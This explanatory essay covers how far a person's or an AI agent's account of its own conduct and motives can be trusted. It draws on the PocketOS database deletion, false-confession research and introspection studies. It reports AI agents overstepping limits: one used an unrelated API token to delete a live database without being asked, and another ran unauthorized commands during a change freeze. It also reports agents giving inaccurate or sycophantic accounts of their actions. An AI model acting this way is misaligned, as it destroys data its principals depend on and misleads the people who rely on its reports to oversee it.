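# Weighing what a person or an AI system says about its own conduct and motives

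## What a self-report is and what it can prove

A self-report is a statement a source makes about its own conduct, motives or inner workings. A suspect who confesses to a burglary makes one, and so does a prosecutor who tells a judge why she struck a juror. In recent years investigators have also had to deal with self-reports from AI systems, mostly from software agents that work on a company's computers and later answer questions about what went wrong. The source is often the only witness, at least to its own reasons, so whoever makes the finding must decide how much its statement alone can prove.

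### The PocketOS deletion

A case from April 2026 shows most of the difficulties. PocketOS is a small American company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, used Cursor, an AI coding tool, with Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 April, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the tool deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depend on. Crane gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day.

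By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into login details that did not match. It searched for an API token, a kind of password that gives one program access to another, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and had not known that it could also be used to delete storage. The agent used it to send one deletion command to Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept the backups in the same storage volume as the data, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy that Crane could restore was three months old.

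Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. In what Crane called a confession, the agent answered that it had guessed without checking and had "violated every principle" it was given.

Nearly everything the public knows about the case comes from Crane. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, writes that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own diagnosis and is therefore "not wholly reliable". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* has "reportedly" in its title. A few days later, Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirming that the company's system had received and carried out a valid deletion command. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab published a server log or the full record of the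 session.

Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, put the outage at more than 30 hours. Crane wrote on Monday 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all of it again. Abdelwahab also says that Railway keeps separate offsite copies in case of disaster, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the user interface. Crane's first report that the backups were gone was therefore sincere, as far as anyone can tell, but too pessimistic.

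Press accounts were written at different points in the story. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, written before the recovery, called the destruction irretrievable. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reported an estimated three months of lost data and no recovery. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with a summary labelled "AI generated", also reports "significant data loss".

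A more important discrepancy concerns what the agent was told to do. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources". Crane's post mentions no such command, and neither does the agent's statement, which Business Today prints in full. Responsibility could depend on whether the agent misread a command or made the deletion unasked, and a reader of the news coverage cannot tell which happened.

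When critics said that Crane had given the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. But PC Gamer's *Here we go again* quotes him admitting that keeping a production key on a company computer was a mistake. He and Railway also disagree about the key. Crane wrote that every key of this type has unlimited power. Abdelwahab replied that narrower keys existed, but conceded that the steps for creating a key did not make it obvious which kind to pick, and that the easiest route produced one with more access than the work required.

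### Conduct claims and motive claims

The agent's statement contains different kinds of sentences. A conduct claim is the part of a self-report about what the source did, and a motive claim is the part about why the source did it. The table roughly follows the statement's order.

| What the agent wrote | Kind of claim | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Motive | No log of commands. Reasoning text from before the command would bear on it, if anyone kept it |
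| It did not verify, or check whether environments shared the volume | Conduct | The log of its commands |
| It did not read Railway's documentation | Conduct | The log of its commands |
| Its rules forbade destructive git commands without a request | Neither: a claim about its instructions | The text of the rules |
| Crane never asked it to delete anything | Conduct, on the user's side | The user's messages |
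| It carried out the deletion | Conduct | The log, and Railway's server records |
| It did so to "fix" the mismatch | Motive | No log of commands |
| It should have asked first, and violated every principle | A judgement | The rules, read beside the log |
| It did not understand what it was doing | Motive, or state of mind | No log of commands |

A log can settle the negative claims only if it is complete. Even a complete log would show only that the agent opened no page of Railway's documentation that day. The same pages might have been in the model's training data.

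The agent's judgement that it broke every principle looks weaker when the rule it quoted is compared with what it did. The rule covers git, a program that programmers use to track versions of their code. The agent sent the deletion command to Railway, and the command had nothing to do with git. The agent applied the rule by analogy, writing that deleting a database is far worse than the git command in its rule. A fair reader may well accept the analogy, but Crane presented the statement as an admission that the agent had violated each of its rules, and on this rule's wording the agent admitted to more than it had done.

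Crane reports that the agent took a key from an unrelated file and used it for a purpose its owner never intended, which is arguably the most serious step in the sequence. The agent's statement, as he printed it, also omits any mention of the key, so an investigator who relied on the statement alone would have missed this step.

Commentators who did not separate the claims went to opposite extremes. PC Gamer concluded that the AI "knew" it was going against its guidelines and went ahead anyway. That does not follow, because an agent can quote a rule afterwards without having considered it at the time. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* says that a chatbot cannot really confess and should not be expected to assign fault accurately. That warning is sound for the claims about motives and blame, but it goes too far for the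 claims about conduct, which anyone with the log can check line by line.

Other incidents have produced the same mixture. In July 2025 an AI agent from Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, during a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent, when questioned, admitted to running unauthorized commands and to panicking in response to empty queries. A log can confirm the commands but not the panic. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologized.

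### How a language model produces an explanation

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes text and returns a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Software picks one of these words or pieces, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the function again on the longer text. A paragraph takes a hundred or more rounds. Training sets the numbers inside the function. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

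An agent is a language model inside a program, called the harness, that allows it to act. *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* describes how a developer sets up permissions and guardrails, gives the model a task and lets it choose which tools to use and when. To use a tool, the model writes a request, such as a command to run. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The transcript is the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results. Many recent models also write a chain of thought, a working text that comes before the answer or action. Users often see only a summary of it.

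When Crane typed his question, the harness added it to the end of the transcript and the model wrote a continuation by the same procedure as before. The model therefore generated its explanation at that point. It did not look up a stored note of its reasons, because the procedure makes no such note. Only the transcript and the intermediate numbers that the model computes from it carry over from the moment of the deletion. The transcript presumably held the rules, the command, the result and the question of an owner who had just lost his data. A different model that had never touched the database could have read the same text and written much the same confession.

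Chance also complicates self-reports. Suppose that, at the decisive point, the model gave a 5% probability to the deletion and most of the rest to asking the user a question. A full answer to "why did you delete it?" would then have to mention chance. An ordinary transcript shows which continuation the software picked, but not the probabilities.

The explanation may still be true. Someone who reads a transcript can often tell correctly why an agent acted, and the model can do the same. Researchers have begun experiments to test whether a model can do better than an outside reader by drawing on its own internal states. People also often construct their explanations after the event, but they have a memory of having acted, however unreliable, that nobody else has.

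### Access and honesty

Every self-report raises two questions: was the source in a position to know what it reports (access), and is it saying what it believes to be true (honesty)? A source can fail on one and not the other.

The Replit agent is a likely example of failed access. Vanlightly, who writes about software, recounts that after the deletion the agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone forever. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked. The agent seems to have had no sound basis for its answer, and nothing in the story suggests that it was hiding a better one.

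Vicky Pryce, a British economist, knew the truth about her own conduct and lied about it. After a speed camera caught her husband's car in 2003, she declared that she had been driving. The driver was her husband, Chris Huhne, later a cabinet minister, and her statement spared him the penalty points. In 2013 Huhne pleaded guilty to perverting the course of justice, and a jury convicted Pryce of the same offence. Her false statement had also seemed to be against her own interest, and listeners tend to believe statements of that kind.

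The usual safeguards on self-reports mainly encourage honesty. An oath or the threat of a perjury charge gives a witness a reason to say what she believes, but it cannot give her knowledge she lacks. Similarly, training a language model to be candid about its motives will not give it knowledge of them if it has no way of detecting them.

Access can also differ between the parts of one statement. An agent that still has its transcript is better placed to report which commands it ran than most people are to recall an afternoon's work, though this advantage shrinks when a harness shortens or summarises the earlier text, as some do in long sessions. The agent's access to its motives is much more doubtful. With people, the usual presumption is the opposite. Others expect a driver to know why she was in a hurry, even if she badly misjudged her speed.

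### Admissibility, weight and sufficiency

Before a court weighs a self-report, it must decide whether it may consider the statement at all. This is the question of admissibility, and in a jury trial the judge decides it. The statement must be relevant, which is a low bar. Under Rule 401 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case somewhat more or less probable. Other rules exclude some relevant evidence, such as a confession the police obtained by force.

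The weight of an admitted statement is how much it should influence the jury, or the judge if there is no jury. Statisticians express weight as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the statement is to be made if it is true than if it is false.

Sufficiency concerns the evidence as a whole. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Jackson v. Virginia* (1979), the evidence in an American criminal case is sufficient if any rational jury, viewing it in the way most favourable to the prosecution, could have found the crime proved. A statement can be admissible and carry weight, and the evidence can still be insufficient.

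How much evidence is enough depends on the standard of proof. Most civil claims need a preponderance of the evidence, which English lawyers call the balance of probabilities, meaning that the fact is more likely than not. American courts require clear and convincing evidence for some graver civil matters, such as committing a person to a psychiatric hospital against their will, and the Supreme Court has described this standard as "highly probable". A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. English judges usually tell juries that they must be sure, and both English and American courts have been reluctant to put a percentage on this standard. Investigators can act on less. American police need probable cause for an arrest, which means a reasonable ground for belief, and this may fall short of more likely than not. A company reviewing an incident among its own staff or software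 has no fixed standard, and would do well to choose one before it reads the confession.

Corroboration is evidence from outside the report that makes the report more likely to be true, and some courts will not convict on a confession without it. Its value depends on how independent it is of the source and of whatever shaped the report. The many news articles about PocketOS add very little corroboration because they are based on Crane's post.

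Railway's account adds more evidence, but it supports some claims better than others. Abdelwahab prints the deletion command in the same abridged form as Crane, with the volume's number cut off at the same place, so he probably copied it. But Railway ran the server that received the command, restored the data, and changed its software so that such deletions now wait 48 hours. A company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product, so the evidence that the deletion happened is strong. The evidence that an agent sent the command, rather than a person or a script with the same key, is weaker, because Abdelwahab says the server treats them all alike. An investigator would want Cursor's transcript to check who or what sent it.

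Abdelwahab also writes that the agent decided that deletion was a reasonable step toward fixing something unrelated. Railway's servers could not have recorded that reasoning. He most likely got it from Crane's post, and Crane got at least part of it from the agent. Three parties have now made the claim about motive, but the evidence for it is no better than when the agent first wrote it.

From the public evidence, a civil court could easily find that a deletion call destroyed the live database for a time, and could probably find that the agent made the call. It would have much less evidence for deciding whether the agent really believed the deletion would stay within staging.

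### Testimony and first-person authority

These rules reflect an old dispute over whether a hearer needs grounds for believing what someone tells him. In the chapter on miracles in his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume argued that he does. Hume held that people trust testimony because experience has shown them that reports usually agree with the facts, and that they should trust it less where experience shows otherwise. He attributed this agreement to three human qualities: memory is fairly reliable, most people incline to the truth, and they feel shame when caught in a lie. The first concerns access to the facts, and the other two concern honesty. On this view, people have no grounds to trust a new kind of source until it has a track record.

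Thomas Reid argued in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) that trust in testimony comes before experience of its reliability. Children believe what adults tell them long before they can check it. Reid held that people are naturally disposed to speak the truth and to believe others, and that experience teaches them when to withhold belief. In *Testimony* (1992), the philosopher C. A. J. Coady attacked Hume's argument that our trust in testimony rests on experience. Coady pointed out that nobody has personally checked more than a small fraction of what others have told him. If "experience" instead means the experience of mankind, Hume knows of it only through testimony, and his argument is circular. Coady added that an outsider could not interpret the language of a community whose reports bore no relation to the facts, so testimony must be somewhat reliable to exist at all. Reid and Coady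 both hold that a hearer may trust testimony by default, until he sees signs of error or deceit.

This default is hard to extend to a language model. Reid based it on human nature, whereas a model's tendency to write true sentences comes from its training and can change between versions. Coady's argument may justify giving a model some credit on ordinary subjects, since it learned from human writing that is broadly accurate, but that writing contains no information about what happened inside this model on a particular day. Hume's demand for a track record looks like the safer rule here. An investigator can meet it for claims about conduct by comparing a few hundred reports by the same model with their transcripts and counting the errors. There is no equally direct way to check claims about motives.

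People get around this gap with one another by granting first-person authority. If a woman says that she is in pain, or that she believes it is raining, others do not normally ask for her evidence. Philosophers disagree about why. Descartes held that the mind knows itself better than it knows any physical thing. Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), denied that anyone has private access to his own mind. He argued that people find out about themselves much as they find out about others, but with more evidence. Donald Davidson, in "First Person Authority" (1984), accepted this authority and explained it by how people interpret speech. He argued that a hearer can understand a speaker only by assuming that she generally knows what her words mean, and so what she believes when she sincerely asserts something.

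This authority is strongest for present states of mind and weaker for the causes of past acts. Davidson pointed out in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Suppose a driver who speeds every day sincerely says that she was speeding this time because her child was sick at home. She is well placed to know that she was worried, but her sincerity does not establish whether the worry or the habit caused her to speed. The PocketOS agent's remark that it deleted the volume to "fix" the mismatch is the same sort of causal claim, and the agent lacks the long record of ordinary dealings that leads people to take a driver's word.

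## Establish how the report was obtained

Before an investigator decides how much a statement proves, she should find out what the questioner said. Suppose a suspect says he threw the knife into the canal, and divers then find it there. His statement is strong evidence that he knew where the knife was if nobody had mentioned a canal to him, but much weaker evidence if a detective had asked him ten minutes earlier whether he threw it there. A typed statement looks the same in both cases, so the investigator needs a record of the questioning to know which one happened.

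### How innocent people come to confess

The psychologists Saul Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman sorted false confessions into three types in 1985, and researchers still use their scheme. In a voluntary false confession, someone confesses without pressure from the police, perhaps because they are mentally ill, want fame, or want to protect someone else. About 200 people confessed to the 1932 kidnapping of the aviator Charles Lindbergh's baby.

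In a compliant false confession, the suspect knows he is innocent but confesses to escape questioning or gain a promised benefit. Violence still produces some of these confessions. Levy (2026), in *April 29; National Registry*, describes six men cleared in 2025 of crimes connected with a 1987 killing in Chicago. Detectives had used violence to coerce false confessions, and DNA on the murder weapons matched none of the six.

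In an internalised false confession, the suspect comes to believe that he committed the crime. *Peter Reilly* (Nirider and Drizin, 2023) describes an 18-year-old whom police questioned in 1973 until he began to think he had murdered his mother. An oath or a penalty for lying would not have helped, because he was not lying.

In 2004, Drizin and Leo published 125 cases from 1971 to 2002 in which an innocent person confessed under police interrogation, the largest such collection at the time. They accepted four kinds of proof: no crime had taken place, the confessor could not physically have committed the crime, the police had caught the real culprit, or scientific tests such as DNA had cleared the confessor. These strict conditions make the cases trustworthy but not typical, because someone who falsely confesses to a burglary that left no DNA will probably never meet them.

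The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 147 people cleared in 2024, with false confessions in 22 of the cases (15%). By April 2026 the Registry had found 97 exonerations for 2025, and it expects to find more (Levy, *April 14*, 2026). The latest scientific review, *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025), puts the share of false confessions at 13% for everyone in the Registry and 23% for homicide cases. The share is nearly 30% among Americans cleared by DNA, probably because most of those cases are murders and rapes.

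These percentages don't measure the chance that a given confession is false. To calculate that, we would need to know how many suspects confess and how many of those are innocent. The databases leave out innocent people whom the police released before trial, and nearly all those who pleaded guilty to a lesser charge and never reopened the case. Kassin and colleagues conclude that nobody can know the true rate.

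### Long questioning, minimisation and false evidence

*Police-induced confessions* (2010), an earlier review by the same research group, named long interrogation, minimisation and false evidence among the tactics that raise the risk of false confession. Drizin and Leo could establish the length of the interrogation in 44 of their cases, and it averaged 16.3 hours, while routine American interrogations rarely last more than two. Police may question people for longer when they deny a serious crime, so the gap does not by itself prove that length causes false confessions. But a tired suspect has a growing reason to say whatever will end the session, and an innocent one may assume that the truth will come out later.

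Minimisation means offering the suspect a moral excuse, for instance that the victim provoked him or that anyone might have done the same. The interrogator promises nothing, but the suspect may infer that a confession will bring a lighter sentence. Using false evidence means lying to the suspect about the proof against him. The criminologist Richard Leo told The Sun Magazine about a woman in upstate New York whose baby had been injured. The police decided to give her a lie-detector test and tell her she had failed, whatever the result. American courts have generally allowed such lies since *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969), though several states have begun to restrict them for young suspects.

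In 1996, Kassin and Katherine Kiechel tested the effect of false evidence. They told fewer than 80 students that the study measured reaction times. Each student typed letters that another person read aloud, and the experimenter warned them not to touch the ALT key because it would crash the program and destroy the data. After a minute the computer appeared to crash, and the experimenter accused the student of pressing the key. None of the students had pressed it, and all of them at first denied pressing it.

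Kassin and Kiechel had some students type quickly and others slowly. The person reading the letters, who worked for the experimenters, told some students that she had seen them hit the key and told others that she had not seen what happened. The experimenter then wrote out a confession and asked the student to sign it. Afterwards the researchers noted whether students told a stranger in the waiting room that they had done it, and whether they could "remember" how.

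| Pace | Witness claimed to have seen it | Signed | Told a stranger they did it | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | No | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Fast | No | 65% | 12% | 0% |
| Slow | Yes | 89% | 44% | 6% |
| Fast | Yes | 100% | 65% | 35% |

The pace matters because someone typing quickly cannot be sure where each finger landed, so the students found the witness's lie harder to reject. Some of them then confabulated, meaning they sincerely gave an invented explanation, such as having hit the key with the side of a hand.

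Pressing a key by accident is no crime, and a student risks almost nothing by admitting it. Melissa Russano and colleagues partly addressed this objection in 2005 by using a more serious accusation. They asked more than 300 students to solve problems, some of the problems alone, and had a partner tempt half of the students into sharing an answer. An experimenter then accused everyone of cheating. Without special tactics, 46% of the guilty students and 6% of the innocent ones signed a confession. With minimisation, the figures were 81% and 18%, and with minimisation and an offer of leniency, they were 87% and 43%.

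In that experiment, a guilty student was nearly eight times as likely to confess as an innocent one when the experimenter used no tactics, but only twice as likely when he used both. The tactics produced more confessions, but made each one much weaker evidence of guilt. A real suspect faces prison rather than a talk with a professor, so courts should not rely on these ratios. The direction of the effect is more likely to hold, because minimisation and offers of leniency lead innocent people to confess as well as guilty ones.

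### How a false confession comes to contain true details

Police and juries often reason that a confession must be true if it contains facts that only the culprit could know. In *Substance of False Confessions* (2010), the legal scholar Brandon Garrett examined 40 cases in which DNA later cleared a person who had confessed. In 38 of them, the police said that the suspect had volunteered accurate details of the crime. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke University, where Garrett is faculty director, has since extended this work to 455 DNA exonerations, more than 100 of which involve false confessions. In nearly all of those confession cases, prosecutors had argued that only the true culprit could have known the details.

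The innocent people could have got only a few of these details through rumour or luck. In most cases the likely explanation is contamination, where the questioner passes facts to the source. A detective may ask whether the victim was wearing the blue coat, show the suspect a photograph of the room or take him to the scene. The detective keeps asking if the suspect guesses wrong and moves on once he guesses right. The suspect can then repeat the corrected version in a fluent statement. The detective can do all this without meaning to, and may not remember afterwards who mentioned the coat first.

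Much of the damage to a confession's reliability can happen after the suspect has said "I did it", when the police go through the details with him. Garrett points out that American constitutional law does not regulate this stage and that courts do not evaluate whether the resulting confession is reliable.

A detailed confession can also stop the search for better evidence. Damon Thibodeaux falsely confessed to a murder in Louisiana after nine hours of interrogation. The police then did not run the DNA tests that would have proved his innocence, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *False and Contaminated Confessions Prevalent in Death Row Exonerations* (2025).

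### A recorded interrogation

The video of Brendan Dassey's interrogation shows contamination as it happens. Dassey was 16 when two investigators in Wisconsin questioned him on 1 March 2006 about the murder of Teresa Halbach. Prosecutors had already charged his uncle, Steven Avery. The investigators knew that someone had shot Halbach in the head, and they wanted Dassey to say so.

The investigators told Brendan Dassey that they already knew what had happened, and asked what else Steven Avery had done to Teresa Halbach, hinting that it involved her head. Dassey said that Avery had cut off her hair. When they pressed him, he said that Avery had punched her, and then that he himself had cut her throat. Mark Wiegert, one of the investigators, finally said he would just come out and ask who had shot her in the head. Dassey said that Avery had. When the other investigator asked why he had not told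 them before, Dassey said he couldn't think of it.

A written summary could have accurately stated that Dassey told the police Avery shot Halbach in the head, and readers would have taken this as inside knowledge. The video shows that Dassey gave three other answers first, and that Wiegert mentioned the shooting before Dassey agreed it had happened. The detail is therefore no evidence that Dassey was there, though it does not prove he was elsewhere. He also gave other details in reply to open questions, and a reviewer would have to trace each of those the same way.

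Judges disagreed about Dassey's confession even though it was recorded. A jury convicted him in 2007. A federal magistrate judge overturned the conviction in 2016, finding that the investigators had made false promises of leniency to a boy with limited intellectual ability. In 2017 a federal appeals court restored the conviction by four votes to three, holding that the Wisconsin courts could reasonably have found the confession voluntary. Kassin and colleagues name Dassey among the prisoners whose confessions they find "highly concerning".

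His case also shows why the recording has to start with the first contact. The investigators had recorded their interviews with Dassey two days earlier at his school and at a police station, but they then spoke to him at a hotel without recording it, so nobody can check what he learned there.

About 30 American states now require police to record interrogations in custody for some or all crimes. A full recording settles disputes about who said what, and the Innocence Project's *Arizona Needs to Record Interrogations* argues that it also deters illegal tactics and protects honest officers from false complaints. But police can still question a suspect for hours and lie about the evidence while being recorded, and a judge or jury can watch the recording without noticing contamination. The psychologist Daniel Lassiter also found that viewers think a confession is more voluntary when the camera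 shows only the suspect than when it shows the suspect and interrogator equally. Kassin and colleagues therefore recommend a neutral camera angle, along with separate limits on interrogation time, false evidence and minimisation.

### How a question shapes a language model's answer

A language model is open to suggestion more directly than a person is, even though it does not get tired or fear prison, because the question is part of the text it continues. If a user writes, "Why did you ignore the freeze and panic?", the question already includes what the model did and how it felt, and a natural continuation accepts both. Crane also took the deletion for granted when questioning the PocketOS agent, though that premise was almost certainly true.

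Training makes this worse, because developers commonly train models on human ratings, and people tend to rate an answer more highly when it agrees with them. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic studied the resulting habit, known as sycophancy, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). In one test they asked a model a factual question, then said they didn't think its answer was right and asked if it was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. Philippe Laban and colleagues ran a similar test on ten models that year, and the models changed their answers 46% of the time on average.

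Those models are old, and investigators should not apply the figures to current ones. The tendency also shifts between versions of one product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it made the model too quick to flatter and agree with users. An investigator therefore has to measure the rate of false admissions for the model in question rather than look up a general one.

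When an agent apologises for deleting a database, investigators can easily test whether the apology is evidence of responsibility by accusing the agent of something the transcript shows it did not do, such as deleting a second database. An agent that apologises for this as well would probably have apologised for the first deletion whether or not it was responsible. Investigators should not try this on a person, since it is the same deception that Kassin and Kiechel used on their students, but they can run the test on a copy of a model and then discard the copy.

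### The "Don't Ask" experiment

Even a neutral question can interfere with what it asks about. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied researchers' common practice of asking a model to rate its own state with a number. They used eight openly available models of modest size (1 to 27 billion parameters). Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with another model playing the user. After every reply, the researchers asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy it was right now, then removed the question and answer so that the conversation went on as if nobody had asked. They did the same for interest, focus and impulsiveness.

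Martorell and Bianchi compared the ratings with a probe, a measurement of the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. To build the probe for happiness, they told the model to be happy while it answered neutral questions, then told it to be sad, and recorded how its internal numbers differed. The probe score measures how far the numbers at any later point lie in the happy direction. They also checked that shifting the numbers in that direction made the model's replies sound happier. They take no position on whether the models feel anything.

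The ratings barely followed the probe scores from before the question. Of the 32 combinations of model and state, 13 showed a reliable positive link, and even in those the earlier score accounted for only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings. At the point where the model began its answer, 19 combinations showed such a link, and the score accounted for 13.6% of the variation. By then the question had moved the score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the same point in the undisturbed conversation.

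A question about the length of the previous reply moved the scores just as far, so the shift does not seem to come from asking about feelings. Both questions required a bare number instead of ordinary conversation, which may explain much of the shift.

The ratings carried some information about the models' internal states. When the researchers pushed a model's internal numbers along the probe's direction, the rating changed as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations. But the ratings were a poor guide to the particular state the question named. The rating followed the probe for that state more closely than it followed the other three in only 9 combinations, and the larger models did no better on this than the smaller ones.

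The experiment has limits that matter for an incident review. It tested one wording on compressed versions of fairly small models, without letting them reason before they answered. It also collected happiness ratings rather than explanations of actions such as deleting a database. The question does not change the transcript, so the result is more relevant to claims about motive than to claims about conduct. A model could in principle look back at its earlier state when it answers, but Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that the models they tested did.

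### Questioning a person

Before the interview, the investigator should make a dated list of what she knows, noting which facts are not public, so that she can check the source's answers against it. She starts by asking for a full account, such as "Tell me everything you did on Tuesday evening", and lets the source finish. She then asks narrower questions based on what the source has said. She presents evidence that contradicts the account last, because each piece gives the source a fact to repeat. Police in England and Wales have trained in a method of this kind, known as PEACE, since the early 1990s.

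In some interviews, the source's condition matters as much as the questions. Sandra Hemme spent 43 years in prison for a murder in Missouri based on confessions she gave while heavily medicated and in severe pain in a psychiatric hospital, according to the Innocence Project's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). Even if her interviewers had followed every rule about open questions, they could still have obtained a worthless statement. The record should therefore include the source's age, health, medication and lack of sleep, the time of each break, and everything said during it.

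A later reviewer has to reconstruct this history. She can note who first mentioned each detail of the confession and when. If the early part of the record is missing, she should treat any detail the police already knew as possibly coming from them.

### Questioning a model and running it again

The order of questions is the same for an AI agent. The investigator might begin with "List the commands you ran after 14:00 and the result of each", and ask for reasons only afterwards. She should not paste in an incident report or the customer's complaint, since the agent will draw on them as readily as on its own transcript. Before she asks anything, she should save:

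- the exact version of the model, because the provider may change or withdraw it;
- the settings, especially the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word;
- the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the conversation;
- the full transcript with all tool results, and any summary that the harness put in place of earlier text.

The investigator can restart the model from the saved point before each question, so that it keeps no trace of the earlier interview. This is impossible with a human witness, who remembers the previous questions. Martorell and Bianchi used the same technique when they removed each rating question before continuing. The investigator can ask one neutral question twenty times, each time from the same point, and then do the same with an accusing version. She first needs to block the agent's tools, or replace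 them with harmless copies, so that a rerun cannot delete anything.

Suppose the agent writes in twelve of the twenty neutral runs that it mistook the live database for a test copy, in five that it misread a rule, and in three that it does not know. Then the explanation the owner first received was one of several the model might have given. If the accusing version of the question produces "I panicked" fifteen times and the neutral version never does, the accusing wording most likely prompted the claim of panic.

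She can also restart the agent repeatedly from a point before the deletion and count how often it deletes the database again. This tests the agent's conduct, not its explanation, and helps to distinguish a rare accident from something the model does regularly in that situation. A low count doesn't mean the original log is wrong, because the deletion may be something the agent does only once in fifty attempts.

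Investigators can easily overrate agreement between reruns. If all twenty runs give the same reason, the investigator has learned that this model reliably writes that reason when given this text. The runs share the same training, transcript and question, so a mistake caused by any of these will probably appear in all twenty. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable word, so the answers will be nearly identical whether they are true or false. Similarly, a suspect who was fed details of the crime adds no new evidence by repeating his confession to twenty officers. The case file should list the reruns as one source, with the wording of each question and the number of answers that differed.

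## Ask whether the source could know what it reports

Lawyers routinely ask whether an eyewitness could see the street clearly, but they less often ask whether a person knew her own reasons, because most people assume that she did. If she is sincerely mistaken about them, a neutral question and a complete recording will not correct the mistake. For half a century, psychologists have studied how well people know their own reasons, and in the last few years computer scientists have run comparable tests on language models.

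### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. On this account, a woman explaining why she enjoyed a party considers why people generally enjoy parties, settles on the company, checks that her worst enemies were not there, and answers that she liked the people. Her answer may well be true, but she reached it much as a stranger would have, not by looking inward and finding the cause.

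In one of their tests, passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The 52 people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet none mentioned position when the interviewer asked for their reasons. When the interviewer asked directly about position, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some may have denied it to avoid looking foolish. They had also picked situations in which they expected people's reports to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

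Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested whether people know more about their own judgements than an outsider could guess. Women read a long file on someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it praised her academic record, whether it mentioned that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and whether it mentioned a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much these five facts had affected each rating. The researchers could calculate the real effects by comparing readers who had received different files. They also asked outsiders, who saw no file, how such facts would affect such ratings.

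In the table, a correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match at all.

| Quality rated | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much the reader liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers knew what had shaped their ratings of intelligence, but so did the outsiders, whose guesses correlated with the real effects at 0.98. The readers' reports on the other qualities were close to worthless, and they too resembled the outsiders' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider given a general description of the situation. Researchers now apply much the same demanding test to language models.

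### Explaining a choice one did not make

Nobody can be certain why a particular shopper picked her stockings. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in Sweden designed an experiment that avoided this problem. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three of the fifteen pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the photograph they had rejected.

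Participants noticed the swap at the time in only about 13% of these trials. In most of the others they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing a feature that only the wrong face had. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had actually chosen wore none, so earrings cannot have been his reason. The researchers called the effect choice blindness. Johansson, Hall and colleagues remarked in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, yet no experimental programme had continued its work.

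A choice between two strangers' faces matters little, and people may forget it within seconds. Some participants may have described the photograph in their hand without trying to recall their earlier thoughts. The experiment is therefore better evidence about trivial choices than about a decision to leave a marriage or set fire to a warehouse.

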